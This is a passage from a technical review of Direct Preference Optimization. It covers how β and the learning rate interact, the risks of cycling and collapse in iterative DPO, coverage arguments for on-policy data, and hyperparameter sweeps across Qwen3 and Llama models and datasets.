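The slope is never steeper than β/2 for a pair with a positive margin. If β is below $2t$, the slope is under the tolerance from the first step, and the model predicts no training. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the stopping margin rises with β and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero and writing $v = \beta/t - 1$ gives $\ln v = 1 + 1/v$, which has the solution $v \approx 3.59$. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.6$t$, where the stopping margin is about $0.28/t$.

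The tolerance $t$ represents the noise level in the margin's movements divided by $\eta g^2$, so it changes with the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate should halve $t$ and move both the dead zone and the peak to half their previous values of β. Kruzhilov ran HelpSteer3 at a higher learning rate, but tested only three widely spaced values of β, which are too few to locate a peak.

The table compares the formula at $t = 0.0006$ with the results of the HelpSteer3 sweep, which used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and six epochs. The margins and KL values come from validation prompts, at the epoch with the best validation score.

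| β | Predicted stopping margin (nats) | Measured mean margin (nats) | Measured KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 (dead zone) | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0015 | 270 | 73 | 0.61 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
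| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The non-monotone shape also appears in a separate comparison averaged over five seeds, where the final KL per token was 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54 at β = 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. These gaps are far larger than the variation between seeds, so noise does not explain the shape. Most points in the denser sweep have two to five seeds, but the point at 0.3 has only one. The KL values are also very large, since 1 nat per token adds up to 300 nats over a 300-token answer.

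Kruzhilov chose $t$ to match the observed peak, which weakens the agreement with the formula as evidence. A second estimate of $t$, from the shape of the whole curve, gave 0.00064, but it used the same sweep. The measured mean margins are also about a third of those predicted. Kruzhilov attributes this to the fact that the formula gives an upper limit for one pair, while the validation set contains many pairs with very different margins.

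The dead zone is the prediction that fits the results worst. At β = 0.001, inside the predicted zone, the policy reached about two-thirds of the KL it reached at β = 0.01. Even at β = 0.0005, the mean margin was larger than at β = 0.3. Kruzhilov accepts that the boundary is soft and suggests that noise in the updates can still move the policy.

There is a simpler explanation, which needs no tolerance. Treat $g$ as constant and let the margin grow for a fixed time. Kruzhilov's equation for the growth of the margin then gives

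$$\beta\Delta + e^{\beta\Delta} - 1 = g^2 H\beta^2$$

where $H$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. For small β the final margin is proportional to β, since weaker gradients simply cover less distance. For large β it falls roughly as (ln β)/β, because the pairs saturate. The peak comes where βΔ = 2. In this version a run at a small β is slow rather than stuck.

With the values Kruzhilov reports for the start of training ($g \approx 250$ and $H \approx 0.91$), the equation gives margins of about 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001, close to the measured means of 16 and 28. The match may be partly luck, because $g$ comes from the gradient of a whole batch rather than a typical pair. The equation also puts the peak near β = 0.012, about four times too high, possibly in part because the gradients change during training. Neither model is good enough to predict the best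 β for a new run, but slow training explains the movement inside the dead zone better than a hard threshold does.

### Why loss values at different β are not comparable

The loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far in log-probability.

Kruzhilov found pairs of runs in which this happened almost exactly. On UltraFeedback, one configuration used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 10⁻³ and the other β = 0.02 with 5 × 10⁻⁴, each with four seeds. The two had the same ηβ, so their margins grew at similar rates at first. The run with the larger β saturated earlier, and the other caught up in βΔ by continuing to a larger margin.

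| After six epochs | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation DPO loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token (nats) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The two runs had nearly the same loss, but the policy that had moved almost three times as far had a win rate 14 points lower. A Qwen model judged the responses, so the win rates are not comparable with published AlpacaEval scores, but the difference between the two runs is large.

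The effect also appeared on HelpSteer3, where a single pair of runs had nearly equal losses and a tenfold difference in KL. It held less closely on HH-RLHF, where validation losses differed by up to 0.03 even with ηβ matched, so equal products don't guarantee equal loss curves.

Choosing β by the lowest loss is also biased. At a margin of 10 nats, the same policy would have a loss of 0.313 with β = 0.1 but 0.688 with β = 0.001, which is close to the starting value of 0.693. A flat loss curve at a small β is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't learning. The margin or the KL from the reference model is a better guide to how far training has gone. To compare runs, Kruzhilov scores every policy on held-out pairs with the same β, whatever β it trained with.

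### A loss that separates the two roles

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and shifting it so that it equals zero at zero margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centred}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}\right)$$

This is the centred-softplus loss. For a given positive β, it ranks policies in the same order as the DPO loss, so it has the same optimum, if one exists. Its slope is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β, so the learning rate sets the size of the first step and β sets only how quickly a pair's weight falls as its margin grows. In the threshold model, the dead zone and the peak disappear, and a smaller β always gives a larger stopping margin.

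Under plain gradient descent, the new loss with learning rate βη should behave exactly like the standard loss with learning rate η, because the updates are algebraically the same. Kruzhilov's experiments confirm this. On UltraFeedback, the new loss gave win rates of 49.4% and 63.4% at the two values of β, against 48.6% and 62.4% for standard DPO. On HelpSteer3, eight pairs of runs showed no significant difference on any benchmark. These results check the algebra and the code but don't show that the new loss trains better models, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it does.

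In practice, the centred loss helps with monitoring and tuning. The two UltraFeedback configurations whose standard losses overlapped have clearly different centred losses, in one comparison −17.5 and −9.0. With Adam at ordinary values of β, dividing the loss by β barely changes the updates, because Adam cancels the division just as it cancels the multiplication by β in the standard gradient. But the raw gradients become 1/β times as large, or 100 times at β = 0.01, so a fixed clipping threshold would clip the gradients far more often. Any second term in the loss, such as an SFT term, would also need a new weight.

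As β approaches zero, the centred loss approaches −Δ/2, which is linear in Δ. Every pair then keeps its full weight however large its margin grows, and nothing in the loss stops the policy from moving. This is essentially the unweighted objective that produced repeated words in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment. Kruzhilov's runs at β = 0 did learn, with AdamW and a small learning rate, but they were less stable than the runs with a positive β.

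### When a smaller β moves the model further

The usual advice is that a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), whose β is the inverse of DPO's, proves that for a fixed reward, the KL divergence of the exact optimal policy from the reference never falls as regularisation weakens. The KL grows at a rate proportional to the variance of the reward among the policy's answers, so it stops growing only when all those answers have the same reward.

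In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β as different KL budgets. The KL at the end of one epoch clearly depended on β. They used RMSprop, an optimiser of the usual kind, with the same learning rate throughout. RMSprop cancels most of the leading β, so the differences in KL come mainly from the β inside the sigmoid.

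Kruzhilov's sweep is consistent with this for ordinary settings. From β = 0.0025 to 0.3, a smaller β moved the policy further, even under plain gradient descent. The advice failed only below 0.0025, which is a fortieth of the common default of 0.1.

| Situation | Effect of lowering β on the distance moved |
|---|---|
| Exact optimum for a fixed reward | Further, or no change |
| Adam, with a run long enough for many pairs to saturate | Further |
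| Adam, with a run that ends before pairs saturate | Little change |
| Plain gradient descent, β above the peak | Further |
| Plain gradient descent, β below the peak | Less far |

A short Adam run is probably the most relevant case in practice. If margins reach only 5 nats by the end, the weight on a typical pair is 0.38 at β = 0.1 and 0.49 at β = 0.01, so the two runs make similar updates throughout. The learning rate and the number of steps then determine how far the model moves.

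The evidence for the reversal at small β is narrow. It comes from a single author, and the clearest results use plain gradient descent. The models have at most about 4 billion parameters, and all the runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The first gradient is proportional to β in any setup, because this follows directly from the loss. But the location of the peak depends on the setup, so a value of 0.0025 from one sweep shouldn't guide the choice of β elsewhere.

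Whether the learning rate needs adjusting when β changes also depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, a developer who lowers β from 0.1 to 0.01 has to raise the learning rate tenfold to keep the first steps the same size. With Adam, the first steps stay the same size without this correction, and applying it would make them ten times too large.

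## What theory predicts when DPO is repeated on a model's own answers

In iterative DPO, the current model writes the next round's answers and often becomes the next reference model too, so the optimum of a single round isn't enough to predict where the process ends up. Chen and colleagues proved that over many rounds the policy can cycle without settling or concentrate on a single answer. Other theorists have proved that newly generated answers make learning much faster. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the favourable ones assume that the original reference model is kept throughout.

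### A model of repeated rounds

Chen and colleagues consider one prompt with $K$ possible answers. Each pair of answers has a fixed probability that a judge prefers one to the other, and these probabilities need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Two settings between 0 and 1 describe the loop. The weight α determines how closely the reference model follows the current policy $\pi_t$, and λ is the share of answers that the current policy writes:

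$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{fixed}}$$

The reference is a weighted average of log-probabilities, with the remaining weight on a base model that never changes. The other answers come from a fixed source, such as an older model. Each round then trains to its exact optimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(y)\; e^{s_t(y)/\beta}$$

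The formulas here use the standard β, which is the inverse of the paper's. Under IPO, the score $s_t(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats an answer drawn from $\mu_t$. Under DPO, it is the Bradley–Terry score that best fits the preferences among answers drawn from $\mu_t$, and it has no closed form. Most of the paper is therefore about IPO, with DPO versions in an appendix.

Resetting the reference every round and sampling only from the current model gives α = λ = 1. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) calls it typical to use the previous policy as the next reference, and warns that errors learned from noisy labels then carry over into the next round's objective. Generating new answers but keeping the SFT model as the reference gives α = 0 and λ = 1.

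### Cycling under rock-paper-scissors preferences

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + $a$, and that the base model and the fixed source both give the three answers equal probability. A uniform policy stays uniform, because every answer does equally well against it. But if the policy gives A slightly more probability than the others, then C wins more than half its comparisons, so training raises C's probability. B then gains the advantage, and later A does again.

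Close to the uniform policy, each round of DPO multiplies the distance from it by

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\,\beta^2}}$$

When this factor is above 1, the policy spirals outwards and keeps oscillating. Solving for β, DPO is unstable below

$$\beta = \frac{4a\lambda}{\sqrt{3(1-\alpha^2)}}$$

The same result holds for IPO with 1 in place of 16, so IPO's threshold is a quarter of DPO's. Near a 50% win rate, the log-odds that DPO fits change four times as fast as the win rate that IPO uses.

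If α = λ = 0.5 and $a$ = 0.1, each answer beats the next 60% of the time, and the DPO threshold is 0.2/1.5, or about 0.13. The common setting of β = 0.1 is below this threshold, so the distance from the uniform policy grows by about 26% a round, or tenfold in ten rounds. The policy takes between five and six rounds to complete the cycle once. With IPO at the same settings, the distance shrinks by about 42% a round.

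Training can still be unstable with a fixed reference. With α = 0 and λ = 1, the threshold for β in the 60% example is 0.23, and at β = 0.1 a cycle in which each answer wins only 54.3% of the time is enough for instability. With α = 1, no β is large enough to prevent instability if some of the answers come from the current policy. In the 60% example with α = 1, λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 2.5 every round.

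### When convergence is certain

For IPO, Chen and colleagues proved that the policy converges to a single limit, whatever the preferences and the starting policy, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert A\rVert < 1$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of preference probabilities with ½ subtracted from every entry, and $\lVert A\rVert$ is its spectral norm, which measures how far the preferences are from indifference. A developer can satisfy the condition by raising β, using more answers from the fixed source, or anchoring the reference more firmly to the base model. In the 60% example, the left side of the condition is 0.93, so IPO must converge at settings where DPO cycles.

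The DPO version is much stricter:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{\beta\,m^2\,s} < 1$$

$m$ is (1 − λ) times the smallest probability that the fixed source gives any answer, and $s$ is at most ¼ and falls as the fitted scores spread out. With four equally likely answers, β = 0.1 and a completely fixed reference, the condition holds only if the current policy writes less than 0.2% of the answers. It can never hold at λ = 1, when the current policy writes all of them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so DPO may well converge even when the condition is far from met. However, it gives no usable safe setting for on-policy training.

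### Collapse onto one answer

Preferences with a consistent ranking carry a different risk. Chen and colleagues assume strong transitivity, which means that if A ranks above B and B above C, A's advantage over C is at least as large as either of the other two. Under IPO with α below 1, the probability of the top answer eventually satisfies

$$\pi_t(\text{best}) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1}{\exp\!\left(\dfrac{\lambda\,\delta}{2\beta(1-\alpha)}\right) - 1}$$

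where δ is 1 − λ times the smallest gap in average win rate, against the fixed source, between neighbours in the ranking. As λ/(β(1 − α)) grows at a given δ, the bound approaches 1. When α = 1 the collapse is complete, and the probability of every other answer tends to zero.

This formula is weak evidence that sampling from the current policy causes collapse, because δ contains 1 − λ and the bound becomes trivial when all the answers are on-policy. The λ in the exponent is also doubtful, because it comes from a step in the proof that doesn't follow from the update rule. Removing it only strengthens the bound, so the conclusion about collapse still holds. The DPO version has no such factor. If the base model already ranks the answers correctly, the exponent becomes 2δ/(β(1 − α)), and the collapse is again complete at α = 1.

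For DPO there is an exact answer when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues proved that in this case, and only in this case, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on which answers the pairs contain, as long as every answer can appear. The scores are then the same each round and λ drops out. Adding up the rounds shows that the policy tends to

$$\pi_\infty(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/(\beta(1-\alpha))}$$

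A partly moving reference therefore has the same final effect as a fixed one with β(1 − α) in place of β. When α = 1, $n$ rounds have the effect of one round at β/$n$, so three rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.033. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, derive the same compounding for a related method and advise against using the previous policy as the reference in on-policy DPO.

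The effect is large even when one answer is only slightly better. The table shows this for two answers that start out equally likely, when judges prefer the better one 55% of the time and β is 0.1.

| Weight of current policy in the reference (α) | Better answer after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| 1 | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9999% |

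Whether this collapse is a failure depends on the goal. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses the same procedure, with the previous policy as the reference, and presents it as steady progress towards the optimal policy under Bradley–Terry preferences. With exact updates and a unique best answer, the policy can settle only on that answer, which maximises the reward. Kim and colleagues object because their target is the KL-regularised optimum, which keeps some probability on other good answers. Collapse is also harmful if the answer the judge prefers isn't the best one.

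### Simulations with HelpSteer preferences

Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of answers, they picked one attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic preference matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and they excluded the rest. The cycles come from comparing different pairs on different attributes, so the 118 cases don't show how often real judges have cyclic preferences.

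The IPO simulations ran for 3,000 rounds from a uniform policy and matched the theory. Raising α or λ/β made the policy oscillate more on average under cyclic preferences and pushed it towards a single answer under transitive ones. Results varied widely between cyclic preference matrices, as expected, because the theorem proves instability for only one family of cycles.

The DPO simulations only partly agreed with the theory. A smaller β or a larger λ strengthened the cycling, but α barely changed it. The weak effect of α doesn't contradict the theorem, because the instability formula gives the point at which oscillation starts, not its size. But it does weaken the case for using a fixed reference to stop cycling. With transitive preferences, lowering β affected concentration most, and raising α had a smaller effect. Raising λ left the final policy slightly more varied, which fits the Bradley–Terry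 calculation, in which λ has no effect, better than the idea that on-policy sampling drives collapse.

They also replaced each exact probability with the result of five simulated comparisons. The same kinds of behaviour appeared, but training on two samples from the same matrix could collapse or oscillate quite differently, and DPO was especially erratic at aggressive settings.

### How much of this applies to real runs

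Each policy in these simulations was a list of four probabilities, not a language model, and was updated to the exact optimum every round. A real model chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, so it is less likely to collapse onto one answer than onto one style or one way of solving a problem. It also uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change learned on one prompt can spread to others or be undone by training on them.

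In practice, rounds also stop before reaching their optimum. A round that covers only half the distance, measured in log-probability, acts roughly like a complete round with β doubled. In the 60% example, this would raise the effective β from 0.1 to 0.2, above the threshold of 0.13, and the cycle would die out. But pairs with a single label have no finite optimum under DPO, so a long round on them can also move the policy further than the theoretical model assumes.

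Stopping training early in one round can cause the next round to reinforce a mediocre answer, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024). If the first round lowers the answer's probability too little, the model may write it again in the second round. Training then raises its probability if it is preferred to an even worse answer. The paper's theory therefore supports taking several optimisation steps on each batch of new answers.

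Real runs usually last only a few rounds. In the example with α = λ = 0.5, three rounds would only double a small imbalance, which might be hard to notice. But with α = λ = 1, the same imbalance would grow about sixteenfold, and the table shows near-total concentration after three rounds. Running only a few rounds therefore gives limited protection when each round trains close to its optimum and the reference resets every time. The theory is a good guide to the direction of the risk, but its thresholds aren't suitable for choosing β for a language model.

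### Why newly generated answers can speed up learning

The main argument for on-policy data is about coverage. A better policy produces more informative data, which improves the policy further. Suppose the starting model gives the best answer to a prompt with probability 0.1%. Among 10,000 pairs of its answers, only about 20 will contain the best one. If a first round of training raises that probability to 10%, about 1,900 of the next 10,000 pairs will contain it.

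Kim and colleagues made this argument precise for on-policy DPO with a fixed reference (α = 0, λ = 1). Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model covers the target policy, $R$ bound the distance between the two in parameter space, and ε be the acceptable error. Leaving out constants, dimension factors and minor logarithms, the number of comparisons needed is

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

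The offline figure is a worst-case lower bound for any method that learns only from the starting model's answers. With $C$ = 1,000,000, $R$ = 10 and ε = 0.1, offline learning needs on the order of 100 million comparisons. On-policy learning needs about 4.6 million, because high precision no longer multiplies the number of comparisons that poor coverage requires.

The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, labels drawn from the true preference probabilities, and a simple class of policies that includes the target. These assumptions exclude the cycles that cause problems in Chen and colleagues' model. Even with on-policy sampling, every batch must be large enough to overcome the starting model's poor coverage. If that model almost never writes a good answer, it learns little from its own samples. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this case by adding an exploration bonus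 to online DPO, a one-line change. Its guarantee holds even when the starting model explores poorly.

Kim and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to draw half the data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover the possibilities evenly. In their simplified setting, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on $C$. This is close to λ = 0.5 with a fixed reference in Chen and colleagues' model. Both analyses support mixing in answers from outside the current policy, Chen's for stability and Kim's for coverage.

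Other proofs suggest that special exploration isn't always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that if each round samples from the policy that looks best on the data so far, the total shortfall from the optimal policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof depends on every candidate policy staying within a bounded ratio of the reference model, and that limit disappears over many rounds if the reference keeps changing.

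Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers the easier goal of learning which answer is best rather than the whole optimal policy. If the best answer leads by a clear gap and the reference stays fixed, the total error stays bounded however long training continues, and the result extends to online DPO. The learner in this analysis also refits on every comparison collected so far, whereas Chen and colleagues' model uses only the current round's mixture of answers. Keeping old pairs might therefore reduce the cycling they found.

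But a finite error can still be enormous. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, Kang's bound for online learning is at least $e^{80}$ (about $10^{35}$) times looser than the corresponding offline one, so it can't explain an improvement within three or four rounds. The offline result even suggests that a large fixed dataset may be enough if the only goal is to identify the best answer, since under the same assumptions the error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons between the reference model's own answers.

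## Controlled sweeps of β and the learning rate on fixed data

No single pair of values for β and the learning rate works well everywhere. In sweeps that vary only these two settings on fixed preference pairs, the best values depend on the model, the dataset and the benchmark used to select them. The broadest evidence comes from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), which covered eight models and used about 11,800 GPU-hours.

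### The design of the main study

Mahadik and colleagues used five Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and three Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion). They gave every model the same SFT, then ran DPO for one epoch on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference dataset from Olmo 3. With about 259,000 training pairs and a batch size of 128, each run took about 2,000 updates. The loss was standard DPO without length normalisation, so their β is on the usual scale.

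The study trained every model with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). For the Qwen3 models, it added runs where the best settings seemed to lie outside this grid, for a total of 10 to 18 runs per model size. Only the 4B model had runs with β above 0.04, and those stopped at 0.08, so the results don't show how the best β values compare with the common default of 0.1.

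Mahadik and colleagues scored each model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating based on comparisons with other models' answers. The other seven have fixed answers and include GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and IFEval (following instructions that a program can check). They put the scores on a common scale and averaged them over the chat group, the fixed-answer group and all eleven.

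They measured the effect of a poor choice using regret, a scale that runs from 0 for the best run in the comparison to 1 for the worst. Regret doesn't show how far apart those two runs are, so a regret of 1 can mean a ruined model or one that is only slightly worse than the rest.

### How much the settings matter

At 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, which is a 73% win rate. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. If the 295 and 176 point figures refer to the same best run, that gap was about 120 points, and the worst model would lose to the SFT model two times in three.

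Each setting had only one training seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance, though a gap larger than the whole benefit of DPO probably isn't.

The directions of both effects are easier to see in a sweep from chemistry than in chat scores. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to edit molecules to improve their properties while keeping their structure similar. Raising the learning rate generally produced more successful edits but less similarity to the original molecule. Raising β did the reverse, with diminishing returns at the upper end. Both settings controlled how far training moved the model, and the best combination depended on how much similarity the user wanted to keep.

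### Model size

The table shows the best run at each Qwen3 size, with the learning rate in units of 10⁻⁶ followed by β. A dagger marks a learning rate at the edge of the range tested for that model.

| Qwen3 size | All benchmarks | Chat | Fixed-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 8†, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8†, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 8†, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 0.4†, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 0.4†, 0.01 | 4†, 0.01 |
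| 14B | 0.4, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4†, 0.02 |

On the chat benchmarks, the three larger models did best at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than the two smaller ones did. At 4B and 8B that was the lowest rate in the grid, so the optimum could be lower. The 14B result is better supported, because two runs at lower rates did worse. The best learning rate for chat also fell with size across the three Llama models (4, 2 and 1 × 10⁻⁶), although the 8B model comes from a different release.

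Mahadik and colleagues also fitted a smooth surface to each Qwen3 model's chat scores. The estimated best learning rate rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fell through 14B. The rise is much less certain than the fall. The rise also appears in the all-benchmark column, but the learning rate with the highest measured chat score fell from 8 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.6B to 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 1.7B, and the chat ranking at 0.6B depended on the judge.

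β = 0.01 won at every size on the all-benchmark average. It was also the lowest value tested, so the study doesn't show where the optimum for β lies.

The nine shared runs often ranked in opposite orders at different model sizes. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 when they agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On chat benchmarks, it was 0.70 between the 0.6B and 1.7B models and ranged from 0.48 to 0.82 among the three larger models. Every correlation between one of the two smaller models and one of the three larger ones was negative.

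On the nine shared runs, the two smallest models both did best overall with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.01. At 4B the same setting had a regret of 0.997, so a developer who tunes on a small model to save money could end up with nearly the worst setting for a larger one. At 8B its regret was only 0.29, so a larger difference in model size doesn't necessarily mean a larger regret.

Matching the parameter count across model families didn't help either. The correlation between the rankings was 0.67 for the smallest Qwen3 and Llama models, −0.67 for Qwen3-4B and Llama 3B, and −0.40 for the two 8B models. Reuse across families is still common. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, tuned the extra settings of their DPO variants on Zephyr-7B and used the best values for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Those settings control the weight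 on numerical ratings and may transfer better than a learning rate does, but similar model size is weak evidence that they will.

### Moving settings to another dataset

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine runs at each Qwen3 size on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table gives the all-benchmark winners, in the same units as before, and the regret from using one dataset's winner on the other.

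| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's winner on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's winner on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. All the best settings on UltraFeedback use the highest learning rate in the grid, and most also use the highest β, so the true optimum may lie outside the grid.

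Run length, rather than the content of the pairs, may be the main cause. UltraFeedback has only 60,000 training pairs, so its runs lasted about 469 updates instead of about 2,000. A shorter run needs a higher learning rate to move the model equally far. At 8B and 14B, the winning learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is about 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback. At 4B the products differ by a factor of two, and run length doesn't obviously explain why the best β rose too. The two explanations can't be separated because the sweeps covered only two datasets and no run matched the number of updates. A developer who switches to a smaller dataset still has good reason to try a higher learning rate first.

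This result also affects comparisons between datasets. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five preference datasets while holding every training setting constant. An 8B Llama model averaged 54.0 over 14 benchmarks when trained on the Tülu 3 preference data and 51.4 when trained on UltraFeedback. Constant settings favour whichever dataset they happen to suit, so tuning separately for each dataset could narrow or widen that 2.6-point gap.

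### Why the lowest validation loss is a poor choice

The way to choose among runs that takes the least compute is to compare their DPO loss on held-out pairs. Mahadik and colleagues tried this with 1,300 pairs. Picking the run with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on fixed-answer benchmarks and 0.62 on chat benchmarks, while picking at random would average 0.5 if scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst. At 0.6B, the run with the lowest loss scored worst on chat.

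Losses at different β aren't comparable, so Mahadik and colleagues also ranked learning rates separately within each β. The correlation between low loss and the all-benchmark score then ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B, with weaker correlations at the sizes in between. Even with β fixed, therefore, the loss didn't reliably predict the benchmark score.

A deeper reason is probably that the loss measures how strongly the policy separates two existing answers, while a chat benchmark measures the answers the policy writes itself. Reward accuracy, the share of training pairs that the policy orders correctly, has the same weakness, even though rescaling by β doesn't change it. Within each β, reward accuracy tracked the all-benchmark score almost perfectly at 0.6B and 1.7B, but the correlation was −0.23 at 4B and −0.40 at 8B.

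In an earlier experiment, Mahadik and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose 20 settings per model size, with the aim of minimising validation loss. At 14B, it chose a learning rate of 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, about eleven times the best rate in the main grid. In these runs the loss did predict fixed-answer scores fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.67, but for chat the average correlation was only 0.16. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the models in this one had a different kind of SFT and β ranged up to 1. Validation loss may be more useful for ruling out very bad settings than for choosing among plausible ones.

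### Why chat and fixed-answer benchmarks lead to different settings

At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for fixed-answer benchmarks was ten times the best rate for chat. This may be because five of the seven fixed-answer benchmarks don't require the model to write anything, and only compare the probabilities it gives to a few listed answers. A high learning rate could make the model's writing worse, for example by making it repetitive, without affecting those scores. It could still lower chat scores, because the judge reads the whole response.

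The chat benchmarks also agreed with one another much more than the fixed-answer benchmarks did. Across the Qwen3 sizes, the average correlation between the rankings from two chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for two fixed-answer benchmarks. This is partly because the fixed-answer benchmarks are designed to test separate abilities, from physical common sense to mathematics. The option with the best average score across them may therefore be a poor choice for any particular ability.

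Agreement between chat benchmarks doesn't prove that they measure quality, because their judges may share the same biases. Mahadik and colleagues scored every response with two judges, a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 4 model. For models with 1.7B parameters or more, the two judges' overall chat rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses differed too little to judge consistently. Tuning on a very small model is therefore risky, because its ranking may be unstable and may not transfer to larger models.

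Chat benchmarks can also give conflicting results, even on whether DPO improved a model. For the Llama 8B model, AlpacaEval ranked the runs in roughly the opposite order to the other three benchmarks. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) scored models released by SimPO's developers on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4.1 as the judge because the original judge is no longer available. The SFT model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%. Every other preference-trained model also scored below the SFT model, although DPO and the other methods had improved scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

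Choosing the best of many runs by their scores on a benchmark inflates the winner's score on that benchmark, because some of its lead is luck. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) sweeps β and the learning rate, and deals with this problem by choosing the winner on a separate set of evaluations.

### Choosing settings from a partial run

A sweep needs less compute if early results from each run predict its final result. Mahadik and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout training and compared the ranking at each one with the final ranking. After 600 updates, about 30% of a run, the correlation on all benchmarks was 0.85 at 0.6B parameters, 0.90 at 1.7B, 0.85 at 4B, 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B.

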